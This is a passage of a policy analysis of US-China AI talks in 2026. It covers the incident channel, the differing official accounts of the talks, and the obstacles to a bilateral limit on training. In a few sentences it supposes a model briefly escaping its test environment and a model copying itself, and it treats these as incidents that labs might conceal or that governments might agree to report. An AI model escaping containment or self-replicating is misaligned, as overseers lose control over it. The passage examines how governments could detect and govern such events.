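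A large enough American disaster could have the same effect. If a model caused mass deaths in the United States, the disaster would be hard to explain as a failure of regulation, particularly if Chinese developers were six to nine months from building an equally capable model. Beijing would also have less reason to fear falling behind, since Washington would presumably be stopping its own laboratories. A smaller American incident would be ambiguous, and commentary on *Qiushi*'s website has shown how easily such an incident can be used to criticise the United States.

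The leadership might learn late about an incident at a Chinese laboratory. If a model briefly escaped its test environment, the laboratory's managers would know that reporting it could end the project and perhaps their careers. City officials with shares in the company would have similar reasons to keep quiet. Zhang and colleagues recommend investigations that avoid blame, because people then disclose more. This would be a major change for a system that held thousands of officials accountable in the environmental inspections. Without that change, the leadership would be more likely to hear about a public disaster than about the near misses before it.

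### What China and the United States have agreed

US and Chinese officials began talks on AI in May 2024, under President Biden, but the talks then stopped for two years. Trump and Xi agreed to restart them in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xiao Qian, deputy director of a centre for security and strategy at Tsinghua University. Xiao thinks a dialogue could build technical trust and keep the competition between the two countries from causing a crisis, but does not expect it to end the competition.

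The leaders met again in Washington in September. The White House released its account late on 25 September, as reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a communication channel for incidents. Some compared the channel to the Cold War telephone link between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

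The two governments described even the name differently. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects" the switch and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Here the term covers AI in general, so a "super intelligence" dialogue may not be about AI that far exceeds human ability.

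The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Xinhua account also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, and the White House had not yet published an account when the article appeared.

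American officials described more agreement on AI than appears in the written statements from the talks. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA points out that no written statement includes this.

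| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue on AI | White House statement, September | Agreed in May, according to Xiao | Agreed |
| Channel for incidents | White House statement, September | No separate details | Agreed, with the details still open in November |
| AI under human control | Trump spoke of being careful | Xi's remarks in Shenzhen | Stated as an aim |
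| Humans in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | Not in the written account | Spoken only |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, to reporters | A general promise of more cooperation | Spoken only, with no published content |
| A limit on training or capability | None | None | Not agreed |

Neither government's account of the September or November meeting contains a limit on AI development. Trump also did not seem to be considering one. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and anything that would control or stifle it, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* also reports. A training ban would plainly control the technology, even if a deal between two countries might not count as globalist.

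The United States was also making it harder for China to compete. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese companies rent a large share of their computing abroad, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule. An American proposal to stop training would look suspicious to China, because China would be freezing its position just as the United States was weakening it.

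### From a dialogue to a limit

The channel for incidents could still change what Beijing believes. American laboratories are ahead, so they will probably see dangerous behaviour first. If Washington shared the technical details, Chinese engineers could try to reproduce the behaviour in their own models. A successful reproduction would be more convincing than an American warning, which Beijing could dismiss as an attempt to protect America's lead. But the details might reveal how to build a more capable model or a better cyberweapon, so American officials would be reluctant to share them.

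An agreement would also need a definition that both sides could apply. The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in China's draft export controls is one candidate. The two governments would then have to agree how to check each other's data centres, which is much harder than opening a telephone line. A first agreement might therefore cover something narrower, such as reporting any model that copies itself. This would give both governments practice in exchanging information that their companies would prefer to keep secret, but it would not stop anyone from training models.

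Some American politicians want to go much further. After Meta's chief AI officer warned in November that humans might lose control of superintelligence, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. She does not speak for the administration, but a change of opinion in Washington could matter more to Beijing's decision than another warning in *Qiushi*, because stopping would then put China at less of a disadvantage.

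Trump and Xi have more chances to talk. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* expects another meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027. If they negotiated a ban, the months of talks would give Beijing time to prepare that an incident would not. Officials could list the large data centres, draft the licence rules and choose the inspectors, then publish the order on the day the leaders signed.
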